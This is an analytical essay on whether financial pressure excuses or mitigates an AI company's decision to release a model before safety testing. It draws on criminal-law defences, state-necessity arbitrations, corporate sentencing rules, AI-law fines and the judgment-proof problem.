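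If the safety work is what makes a company worth saving, someone could pay for that work without paying for the rest of the company. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that Jones does not specify who should spend the money, and suggests as a natural extension that national governments could do so on behalf of their citizens. A developer close to insolvency could ask a government or a charity to fund or take over its safety team before asking the public to accept an untested model.

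## Does the excuse survive if the company created the pressure itself?

A developer that asks a government or a charity to rescue its safety team will probably have to explain how it ran out of money. AI companies choose how much computing power to buy, and the largest have promised to pay for it years before they know what they will earn. If the bills later make it hard to delay a dangerous model, the company helped create the financial pressure it is using as an excuse.

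Criminal lawyers have three ways of dealing with a defendant who is at fault for creating the pressure. They can refuse the defence altogether, limit it according to the degree of fault, or allow it and hold the person responsible for the earlier conduct instead. The last approach seems the fairest guide to moral blame. Under it, a company that pleads financial pressure has to justify signing the contracts that created the pressure as well as releasing the model.

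### Losing the defence altogether

English law is strict with people who become involved with violent criminals. The House of Lords decided *R v Hasan*, also reported as *R v Z*, in 2005. Hasan worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency, and her boyfriend was a drug dealer with a reputation for violence, according to Hachette Learning. When prosecutors charged Hasan with burglary, he said the boyfriend had threatened him and his family.

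The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018) sets out the resulting rule. People lose the defence of duress if they associate with criminals when they foresaw, or ought to have foreseen, a risk that somebody would use threats of violence to compel them. They lose it even if they did not foresee that anyone would make them commit a crime. The judges wanted to discourage people from associating with criminals.

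Debt can have the same effect. e-lawresources' *The Defence of Duress in Criminal Law* lists two English cases from the 1990s in which drug dealers threatened people who owed them money. The courts treated the debtors as having put themselves in that position. LexPlug's *Williams v. State* describes an American court taking the same view of a man who had worked for a drug organisation to pay off a debt.

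In another English case, Cole borrowed from a loan shark, who threatened him and his girlfriend with serious violence unless he repaid the money. Cole robbed several building societies to repay him. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that Cole could not plead duress, because the loan shark had demanded money but had not told him to commit a crime. A company that releases an unsafe model to pay its ordinary bills is in a similar position, since its suppliers want payment but haven't asked for the release. The example firm can at least say that its investor asked for the early release.

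Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, found that several American states went further and denied the necessity defense to anyone who had contributed to the emergency at all, even blamelessly. If a faulty muffler on a camper started a forest fire and the driver burned a strip of land to stop it spreading, those states would have convicted the driver of arson for burning the strip.

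A complete bar is too strict for companies. Courts have good reason to discourage people from joining gangs, but society generally wants people to start businesses. Almost every new business needs money from someone who may later withhold it, so if taking investment were enough to lose the excuse, almost no start-up could use it.

### Matching the bar to the fault

Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is at fault for causing an emergency loses the necessity defence only for offences that require no more fault than they showed in causing it. Someone who negligently exposes themselves to duress likewise loses the duress defence only for offences that can be committed negligently, but someone who does so recklessly loses it for every offence.

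Robinson thinks these rules are better than a complete bar but finds two main faults in them. One is that they do not make clear what the person must have been careless about. The camper's driver might have been careless about the muffler, the chance of a spark or a forest fire, or the danger to a town. A company's directors might have been careless about the size of a contract, next year's sales, or whether a shortage of money would lead them to cut safety tests. Only the last kind of carelessness has much to do with endangering the public.

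The Code also too readily treats someone who risks coming under pressure as risking committing the crime. A person might knowingly walk into danger to help a relative whom criminals are holding hostage. If the criminals then force the rescuer to rob a bank, it doesn't follow that the rescuer was ever willing to rob one.

### Judging the earlier decision separately

Robinson would keep the defence for the later act and punish the earlier one according to the person's state of mind when they committed it. Even a driver who started the forest fire on purpose should be punished only for starting it, because everyone is better off if the driver then burns the strip and saves the town. If burning the strip were legally unjustified, the owner of the land could lawfully stop it. Two people burning the strip together would also get different verdicts for the same useful act if only one of them had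 started the fire.

Robinson applies the same reasoning to excuses. If fear left somebody unable to resist a threat, that remains true whoever was to blame for the situation.

Alexander (2013), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, reaches nearly the same conclusion and denies that there is any theoretical problem, because we only have to judge a person's blame separately each time they act. In one example, Frank wants to kill Frida but fears a conviction. He knows that the Mob also wants her dead, so he visits its headquarters hoping that someone will threaten to kill him unless he kills her. The Mob makes the threat, and he kills her. Frank has an excuse at the moment of the killing, but he is guilty of murder because he had already begun to carry out his plan when he set out for the headquarters.

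Alexander views the Model Penal Code more favorably than Robinson does, and thinks it gets matters "close to right". Alexander also holds that the results of the earlier act make no difference to blame. On this view, a board that recklessly signs a ruinous contract would deserve the same blame even if an unexpected boom rescued the company. Critics who accept this can object to how a company has financed itself before a disaster, or even a shortage of cash, occurs.

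The table compares the approaches. "Robinson" here means the proposal to judge the earlier act separately.

| Fault in getting into the situation | English duress | Code's duress | Code's necessity | Robinson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | No defence | No defence | No defence to offences of recklessness or negligence | Defence for the later act, but liable for the earlier one if reckless about the eventual harm |
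| Negligent | No defence | No defence to offences of negligence | No defence to offences of negligence | Defence for the later act, but liable for the earlier one if negligent about the eventual harm |
| None | Defence | Defence | Defence | Defence |

Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that criminal law mainly refuses a defence to people who contrived it, on the ground that they have "unclean hands". Most theorists would instead grant the defence and punish the contriving. Christopher finds this seemingly paradoxical, because trying to obtain a defence becomes a reason for guilt. The paradox is less troubling for companies, because they seldom run short of money in order to be excused and are usually criticised for taking too big a gamble.

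A more practical worry is that the directors might escape blame both for signing the contracts, when any danger to the public was remote, and for releasing the model, when they were desperate. But they made many decisions in between. Alexander describes a character who tricks a man into believing she means to kill him, and blames her both for the trick and for later failing to tell him the truth. The example firm's directors likewise had months to renegotiate the contracts, cut other spending or warn the investor that the tests might take longer, and each month they did nothing adds to their fault.

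Judging each decision separately also helps a director who joined the board after the company signed the contracts. That director did not create the pressure, though a careful candidate would have asked about the company's debts before accepting the job. The company cannot use this defense because it signed the contracts itself.

### When a state helps to cause its own crisis

The closest parallel to a company in this position may be a state in a financial crisis. Like a company, it makes decisions through changing groups of people, and outside events usually contribute to its troubles. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out when such a state may plead necessity as an excuse for breaking an obligation in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility (2001). The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent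 peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. The state may not plead necessity at all if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

Read literally, the last condition would rule out almost every plea based on an economic crisis, because governments always have some influence on their economies. The Commission's commentary therefore requires the contribution to be substantial and not merely incidental.

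Two tribunals applied these words to Argentina's economic collapse and reached opposite conclusions. In the 1990s Argentina had attracted foreign investment in its gas industry by letting companies calculate their charges in dollars. At the end of 2001 it froze bank deposits and defaulted on its debt amid deadly riots. In January 2002 it abandoned the peso's fixed exchange rate and converted the gas charges into pesos, which were soon worth far less. Two American investors, CMS and LG&E, brought separate claims for their losses.

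The tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005) rejected the plea of necessity and awarded CMS about $133 million. It accepted that the crisis was severe but thought the government had other ways to respond. It also found that successive governments' policies had contributed significantly to the crisis, even though events abroad had made it worse.

In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), the tribunal excused Argentina from liability for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003. It thought the state needed to act quickly to keep the country functioning, and that an economic recovery package was the only way to do so. It held that LG&E had not proved Argentina helped cause the crisis, and gave the government credit for trying to reduce its severity. Argentina still had to pay about $57 million for losses outside that period.

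Both investors complained about the same measures in the same industry, so the facts can't explain the difference. One arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals. The tribunals disagreed about how bad the crisis had to be and about what else Argentina could have done. They also used different sources of law. LG&E's tribunal relied mainly on a clause in the investment treaty that allowed measures necessary for public order or essential security, and cited Article 25 as support. CMS's tribunal read the conditions of Article 25 into that clause. A committee that reviewed the CMS award in 2007 criticised this reasoning, but had no power to overturn the award for a mistake of law.

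The important disagreement about prior fault was over who had to prove it. The LG&E tribunal expected the investor to show that Argentina had contributed to its own crisis, while the CMS tribunal looked at the government's record and found that it had. The CMS approach seems fairer for an AI company. A government's budgets and exchange-rate policy are mostly public, but outsiders rarely see a company's contracts or the forecasts its board used. The company should therefore have to show that it didn't cause its own shortage, much as British taxpayers must show that events outside their control caused theirs.

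The LG&E tribunal was right, however, to ask what Argentina did once the crisis had begun. A company that cuts its costs and looks for new money at the first sign of trouble deserves less blame than one that keeps hiring. Still, comparing a company to a state favors the company. A country of 37 million people cannot close, and its people need hospitals and police whatever their government has done. The two investors had also chosen to do business in Argentina, and money could cover their losses.

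### What AI companies have promised to pay

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to a document it filed before selling shares to the public. An amendment eight days later raised the figure to $900.9 billion, with payments stretching to 2045. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

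Some of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is avoidable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion, nearly a quarter, is subject to conditions or rights to terminate. But the total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

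These commitments do not mean Anthropic is in trouble now. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would cover about two years of payments at the first year's rate, even if the company earned nothing. But its position depends on growth. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, the remaining payments average about $117 billion a year, while revenue at the third quarter's rate would be $68 billion a year.

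OpenAI has made promises on a similar scale. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The following February, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect around $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and a spending target is not a contract. But if a company can lower its plans when investors become nervous, those plans bound it less firmly than the first figure suggested.

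The size of these promises led to a public argument about who would pay if they went wrong. On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop", or guarantee, could make it cheaper to borrow money for chips. Within hours she withdrew the remark and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said other companies would replace any that failed. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix.

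Altman's answer makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody could fairly expect it to accept failure, because its own chief executive had said it should. A company that counts on a rescue may honestly fail to foresee that its debts could put pressure on its safety work, but after that week OpenAI had little reason to count on one.

### What could a company foresee when it signed?

Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its financial commitments and that it expected its growth to slow, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). It owes much of that money even if its customers use little computing power, and many of those customers can leave with little or no notice.

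Companies list every imaginable risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning doesn't prove that the directors thought the danger likely. Amodei had been more specific in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year, and he was explaining why it would not buy enough computing power to match that trend. If the growth came a year late, he said in remarks quoted by Fortune, "no hedge on Earth" could save a company that had bought that much from bankruptcy. Someone who has made that calculation can't later say that a shortage of money was unforeseeable.

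Anthropic also foresaw the danger to the public. In the same document, the company warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

The directors can foresee a shortage of money and know that the technology is dangerous without foreseeing that the shortage would make it more dangerous. On Robinson's approach, they are reckless about the eventual harm only if they realised that a lack of money might lead them to cut corners on safety. If they should have realised this but did not, they are negligent.

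Amodei has suggested that some rivals belong in the second group. According to The Decoder, he implied that OpenAI did not really understand the financial risks it was taking, though a competitor's opinion is weak evidence. If he is right, OpenAI would be less blameworthy than a company that understood the risks and ignored them. It would still deserve some blame, because directors who commit hundreds of billions of dollars have a duty to understand what could go wrong.

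### Does financial strain make companies less safe?

No one has published a good test of this for AI developers, but economists have studied it in older industries. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examined 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents afterwards, and the link was clearest among smaller carriers. This pattern appeared even though airlines were heavily regulated and inspected throughout the period.

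In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw combined injury records from individual American workplaces with the accounts of the companies that owned them. Injury rates rose when a company had more debt or unexpectedly lost cash, and fell when it unexpectedly gained cash. The link with debt might exist only because badly run companies have both more debt and more accidents. The link with unexpected gains and losses is harder to explain that way, so money itself is probably part of the cause. The study also found that injuries substantially reduced a company's value, so the savings on safety were often bad for shareholders too.

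This can happen even when a company is not close to bankruptcy. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), found higher injury rates when companies had met or only just beaten analysts' profit forecasts than when they had missed the forecasts or beaten them comfortably. Managers straining to reach a target seem to push their workers harder or spend less on protecting them. The finding is relevant to AI developers that go public and then have to satisfy analysts every quarter.

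In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (2013), Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios measured airlines' lost luggage and late flights, which are less serious than safety failures. Service got worse when airlines were in financial distress but improved in bankruptcy. If safety follows the same pattern, the months when directors are struggling to avoid bankruptcy may be more dangerous than bankruptcy itself. This would count against a board that cut safety tests to avoid bankruptcy.

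These studies cannot show how much an AI company's debts increase the risk to the public, because an AI model is very different from an aircraft or a factory. Injuries and lost bags are common enough to count, but a catastrophe might happen once or never. Leading developers also employ people whose main job is safety, and OpenAI accepted heavy costs to secure its systems in 2026. The studies do show that the danger is ordinary and well known. Rose's results had been in print for 35 years when the largest computing contracts were signed, so a director could not credibly say that nobody could have predicted a link between money and safety.

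### Did rivals force the spending?

An AI company could reply that it had no real choice about the contracts either. Data centres take a year or two to build, so the company has to order computing power long before it knows how many customers it will have. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* (2025) summarises Amodei's view that a company loses customers to competitors if it buys too little and risks bankruptcy if it buys too much. According to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Anthropic told investors that its commitments were necessary because the supply of computing power would be the main limit on AI.

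This reply has some force, but it requires the company to show that it was under irresistible pressure when it signed. That is a weaker excuse, because at that point the company usually had money in the bank, several possible suppliers and time to negotiate. By ordering less, it risked losing some future customers, but a company that falls behind can survive.

Amodei's remarks suggest that ordering less was possible. In December 2025 he called the choice a "real dilemma" but thought some companies were taking too much risk, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). Two months later, he accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers because it had held back. Anthropic has since made much larger commitments, but they run for up to two decades and fall well short of the trillion dollars a year he had ruled out. If one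 leading developer could limit its orders for fear of bankruptcy, others could have limited theirs to avoid having to cut safety work.

Companies can also buy computing power under agreements they can cancel. Anthropic's agreements with Elon Musk's company xAI could cost it up to $84.5 billion by 2029, but KSL reports that Anthropic can cancel most of them with 90 days' notice. About 80% of the $518 billion it then expected to spend with six partners was either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term agreements, which cost significantly more. A company that wants to be able to stop may therefore have to pay for that ability in advance, as other businesses pay for insurance.

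The other reply is that every business takes on obligations. A bakery signs a lease and borrows for an oven, and no one calls it reckless if it later struggles to pay. This reply holds for most business debts. On Alexander's account, blame depends on the risks people believe they are creating for others and on their reasons for creating them. Building something useful is a good reason to borrow, and most business debts put only the business and its creditors at risk. The reply does not cover a bakery that could repay its loan only by selling bread it had not checked for contamination, because that would put its customers at risk too.

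The same test can separate ordinary optimism from prior fault at the example firm. Suppose the firm signed its computing contract six months ago, when it had $60 million and was spending $3 million a month. The contract added $2 million a month, so the money would last twelve months instead of twenty. The directors expected revenue from the new model from the tenth month, two months before the money ran out. If the previous model had been four months late, the directors could foresee that they would probably need more money before this one was ready, and that whoever provided it might want a quick launch. With a contract half the size, the money would have lasted fifteen months, long enough to cover the same delay.

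If the previous models had all arrived on time, a two-month margin might have been reasonable, and the directors would have little to answer for if an earthquake then closed the data centre. Most real cases will fall between these two. The best evidence of where a case falls would be what the board discussed before it signed. Directors who had asked how long the company could survive a failed safety test, and had set aside enough money to wait that long, could say that the pressure came from outside. If nobody asked, the directors may still have been desperate by the time they released the model, but they would be partly to blame for that.

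## Should financial hardship reduce the penalty?

Directors who helped cause their firm's money trouble may have no excuse, but they can still ask for a lower penalty. They might argue that the pressure made them less to blame, which applies the moral idea of a partial excuse to sentencing, or that the company cannot afford the fine. Courts that sentence companies rarely accept the argument about blame but often accept the one about inability to pay.

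Blame depends on the financial pressure when the directors acted, while ability to pay depends on the company's accounts when a judge sets the fine, perhaps years later. If the example firm's early release broke a safety law but made the firm rich, it could still argue that it had been desperate, but not that it couldn't pay. A rich company that carelessly skipped its tests and later lost its money could argue only that it couldn't pay.

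### American sentencing

American federal judges start from sentencing guidelines written by a government commission. For many years, these allowed a lower sentence for people who acted under coercion or duress that fell short of a full defence. The version from the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2013) ordinarily required a threat of physical injury, substantial property damage or something similar, and ruled out "personal financial difficulties and economic pressures upon a trade or business". A business owner could therefore ask for leniency because of a threat of arson, but not because of looming bankruptcy. Older commentary in Justia's *Departures from the Guideline Fine Range* shows that companies could use these provisions where relevant, so the exclusion applied to them too.

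The U.S. Sentencing Commission removed most provisions of this kind in November 2025. According to its *Appendix B Part III* (2025), it intended the change to be "outcome neutral", and judges may still consider the same facts. A company can now ask a judge to consider financial pressure without a guideline against doing so, but the commission did not say that its old reasoning was wrong.

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a judge may lower a company's fine if the company cannot pay it. The judge usually sets the range for the fine by multiplying a base fine by two numbers that depend on the company's culpability score. The score goes up if senior managers took part in the offence and down if the company reported it. For example, if the base fine is $10 million and the score is 7, the multipliers are 1.4 and 2.8, so the fine should be between $14 million and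 $28 million. If the company could pay only $6 million without risking closure, even in instalments, the judge may lower the fine to $6 million. The score stays at 7 because inability to pay does not make the company less culpable.

The judge may not reduce the fine by more than is necessary to avoid substantially jeopardising the company's survival. This reduction is optional, but the judge must lower a fine that would leave the company less able to compensate its victims. Resch (2026), in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, lists the subjects of seven amendments due to take effect in November 2026. They include an inflation adjustment to the base fines, but not inability to pay.

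### What prosecutors ask

Many corporate cases end in a settlement, so prosecutors often have to decide whether a company can pay. Benczkowski (2019), in *Evaluating a Business Organization's Inability to Pay a Criminal Fine*, set out how the US Justice Department's Criminal Division should do this. The company must first agree on the fine that would be appropriate if it had the money, so that hardship does not affect the assessment of how serious the offence was. It must then prove that it cannot pay. Prosecutors use a questionnaire to request five years of audited accounts, the past year's cash-flow forecasts, the pay of the ten best-paid employees and any correspondence with lenders about new credit.

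Prosecutors also ask what caused the hardship. They look for dividends or loans to the owners, deals with related companies, and recent spending on expansion or acquisitions. An AI company would have to explain its computing contracts. The memo does not require a company that caused its own hardship to pay in full. Prosecutors may ask about the cause partly because owners who took money out last year may be able to put it back. They then ask whether the company could borrow, claim on insurance, or sell assets or shares. If the example firm's founders could raise the money by accepting a smaller stake, the firm would not count as unable to pay.

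Under the memo, prosecutors may consider layoffs, unpaid pensions, product shortages and serious disruption to competition, but should normally ignore slower growth, delayed products, smaller bonuses and cancelled hiring. Fear of falling behind rivals would therefore not normally lower an AI company's fine. A reduction of more than 25% needs approval from the head of the division or a delegate.

In March 2026 the Justice Department replaced its divisions' separate corporate enforcement policies with one for the whole department, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The 2019 memo deals with a narrower question, and whether the new policy affects it is unclear. Under the new policy, companies that report their own misconduct may avoid charges or pay much less. A developer that has broken the law and is short of money would therefore probably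 gain more by promptly reporting its misconduct than by arguing that it can't afford the penalty.

### How money can both raise and lower a fine

English judges have explained why a shortage of money can count both against a company and in its favour. In 1998 the Court of Appeal considered fines of £48,000 for four safety offences by F. Howe & Son, an engineering firm with a net profit of about £27,000 a year. According to The Independent's *Friday Law report* (1998), the court held that the law required the same standard of care whatever a company's size or financial strength, and that running a risk "specifically to save money" made the offence worse. But it also took the firm's resources into account and reduced the fines to £15,000.

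These rulings are consistent because they concern different steps in sentencing. A judge first decides how serious the offence was, and cutting safety to save money makes it more serious. The judge then sets a fine that would suitably punish this offender, since £15,000 may hurt a small workshop more than £1 million hurts a supermarket chain.

A company that pleads financial pressure therefore takes a risk. To show that the pressure explains the early release, the example firm's directors would have to say that they cut the tests because of money, and so admit the aggravating factor. They would do better to prove that the firm is poor now, when the penalty is being set.

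A company can act unsafely without having decided to save money. In *R v Friskies Petcare UK Ltd* (2000), a welder had died from an electric shock inside a metal silo at a cat food factory. The trial judge thought the company had put profit before safety by keeping the other silos running, and fined it £600,000. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It said that in many such cases nobody "consciously sits down and works out the expense" of stopping work, and people get on with the job without assessing the risk. It also thought fines over £500,000 were mostly for public disasters, and reduced the fine to £250,000. The example firm's directors could not use this argument, because they read a memo about the missing tests and held four meetings.

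### When the fine may close the company

In September 2008 Alexander Wright, a geologist, was taking soil samples in an unsupported pit when it collapsed and killed him. His employer, Cotswold Geotechnical, had eight staff and had already failed to follow official advice about such pits. In 2011 a jury convicted it of corporate manslaughter, an offence for organisations whose gross mismanagement causes a death. The judge fined it £385,000, which was 116% of its turnover in the year of the accident, according to Mondaq's *Case Law Update* (2011). The fine was still below the £500,000 minimum in the guidelines at the time, because of what CMS's *Corporate manslaughter conviction* calls the company's "parlous financial state".

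Hardship reduced the company's fine but did not entitle it to a fine it could survive. The judge let the company pay over ten years and said that a larger fine would close it and four people would lose their jobs. Even this fine might close it, which the judge called "unfortunate but unavoidable", according to Construction Enquirer. The Court of Appeal refused the company permission to appeal and accepted that putting a company out of business might be an acceptable consequence of a manslaughter conviction, according to LCCSA's *R v Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings Ltd* (2011). Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* (2017) reports that the fine and the legal bills eventually made the company insolvent.

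The current English guideline, the Sentencing Council's *Corporate manslaughter*, keeps both parts of this approach. It lists "cost-cutting at the expense of safety" as an aggravating factor, and judges should normally add to the fine whatever the company saved by breaking the law. They then consider how the fine would affect staff, customers and the local economy, but not shareholders or directors. If a company does not produce reliable accounts, the court may conclude that it can afford any fine.

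Judges had already considered how much money directors and shareholders took out of a company. In 2012 a court fined Lion Steel £480,000 after a worker fell through a roof, keeping the fine down partly to protect 142 jobs. According to Northumbria University, the judge noted that the directors did not pay themselves extravagant salaries and that shareholders had received no dividend for three years. A start-up that claimed financial hardship while paying its founders millions would get less sympathy.

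### Fines under competition law and AI laws

The European Commission is stricter about hardship when it fines companies for cartels. Its 2006 guidelines allow a reduction for inability to pay only in exceptional cases, and making a loss is not enough. The company must show with objective evidence that the fine would irretrievably endanger its viability and cause its assets to lose all their value. An AI developer could hardly meet this condition if other companies wanted to buy its data centres and models.

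The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets lower maximum fines for small firms, whether or not they are in financial difficulty. For most offences, the maximum is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, it is whichever is lower. For breaking one of the rules on high-risk systems, the two figures are €15 million and 3% of turnover, so the maximum is at least €15 million for a large company but €300,000 for a start-up with a turnover of €10 million. A small firm with rich backers gets the lower limit, while a large one close to bankruptcy does not. The separate article on fines for providers of general-purpose models has no such exception for small firms.

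The US states of New York, California and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. These laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires independent audits from 2028. The table compares some of the maximum fines with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or about $185 million a day.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time in which Anthropic earns that much |
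|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 minutes, or 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |

Hardship could hardly matter under the two American laws in the table. They reserve these fines for developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. A developer that large can still lose money, as Anthropic did in that quarter, but the maximum Californian fine would have added less than 0.2% to its $567 million operating loss. A hundred such fines would equal about 13 hours of its revenue. Fines this small also do little to deter a company that could gain billions by launching first.

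The European maximum would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at the third quarter's rate. That is a serious sum, but only about 1.4% of the cash, investments and credit it had available in September. English judges can also go beyond the normal range of fines for very large companies. The guidelines have had new wording on this since June 2025. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the wording sets no threshold because it should be "obvious" when a company is that large. A leading developer would have a real claim of hardship only if it had already lost most of its money, or if its model had done enormous damage.

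### The judgment-proof problem

A company that could not pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one. Steven Shavell, who studies the economics of law, called this "the judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article.

Suppose the example firm's model has a 2% chance of causing $2 billion of damage, and finishing the tests would reduce this to 1%. The tests cost $10 million and lower the expected damage by $20 million, so they are worth doing. But the firm has only $30 million. It can't lose more than that, so the tests reduce what it can expect to pay in damages by less than half a million dollars, and an owner who cares only about money would skip them.

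The legal rule on damages makes some difference. If the firm had to pay for any damage its model caused, however careful it had been, the tests would pay for themselves only if it had more than about $1 billion to lose, since 1% of $1 billion is $10 million. If it had to pay only when it had skipped the tests, finishing them would remove the whole 2% chance of paying, so about $500 million would be enough. Shavell likewise found that a negligence rule reduces the problem but does not remove it. The example firm has far less than either amount, and a larger fine would not give it more reason to test.

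Lowering a fine because a company cannot afford it can give owners a reason to keep little money in the company. Suppose a company has $20 million and deserves a fine of $30 million. If the judge imposes the full fine, the owners lose everything they have in the company. If the judge lowers it to $12 million to keep the company open, they keep $8 million. Owners who expect this might pay themselves dividends or put a risky model in a separate subsidiary. English courts normally look only at the accounts of the company before them, unless someone shows that a linked company's resources are available.

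There is a good case for sparing employees. Most had no vote on the release, and some may have argued against it. An office cleaner may take longer than an AI researcher to find another job. Closing the company can also hurt its victims if they depend on its future earnings for compensation. But nearly every punishment harms innocent people, such as prisoners' families, and judges do not usually cancel a deserved sentence for that reason.

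The case for reducing a penalty to protect creditors depends on who they are. A bank can ask about safety tests before it lends $50 million, and it has more reason to ask if it could lose the money in a disaster. A caterer with an unpaid invoice has no such influence. An investor that demanded an early release has the weakest claim to protection, because it helped cause the offence and expected to profit from it.

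Courts can penalize a company's owners while protecting its employees. The legal scholar John Coffee proposed in 1981 that companies should pay some fines in new shares instead of cash. The owners would then hold a smaller part of the company, while its cash and jobs would be largely unaffected. This works only if the shares are worth something, which they may not be after a disaster.

Judges can also punish the people in charge, so that directors have something to lose even when their company does not. After a worker died under a road-sweeping lorry, Mobile Sweepers had only £12,000 in assets, so in 2014 a court fined the company £8,000 and took the rest in costs. The court also fined its sole director £183,000 and banned the director from running companies for five years, according to Northumbria University.

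A court can also supervise a company that cannot pay a fine. Under the American guidelines, a judge who does not fine a convicted company must put it on probation. The conditions can include a compliance programme and unannounced inspections of its books. They must relate reasonably to the offence, so a judge could presumably order an AI developer to finish its safety tests before another release, which may protect the public better than a fine would.

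All of these penalties come after the offence. Lawmakers could instead require a developer to hold enough insurance or capital before it releases a dangerous model. This would keep some careful start-ups out of the market, so the amount should depend on how much damage the model could do. A firm that sells a tool for summarising documents might need very little. The example firm, which has $30 million and could cause $2 billion of damage, would have to find an insurer or delay the release.
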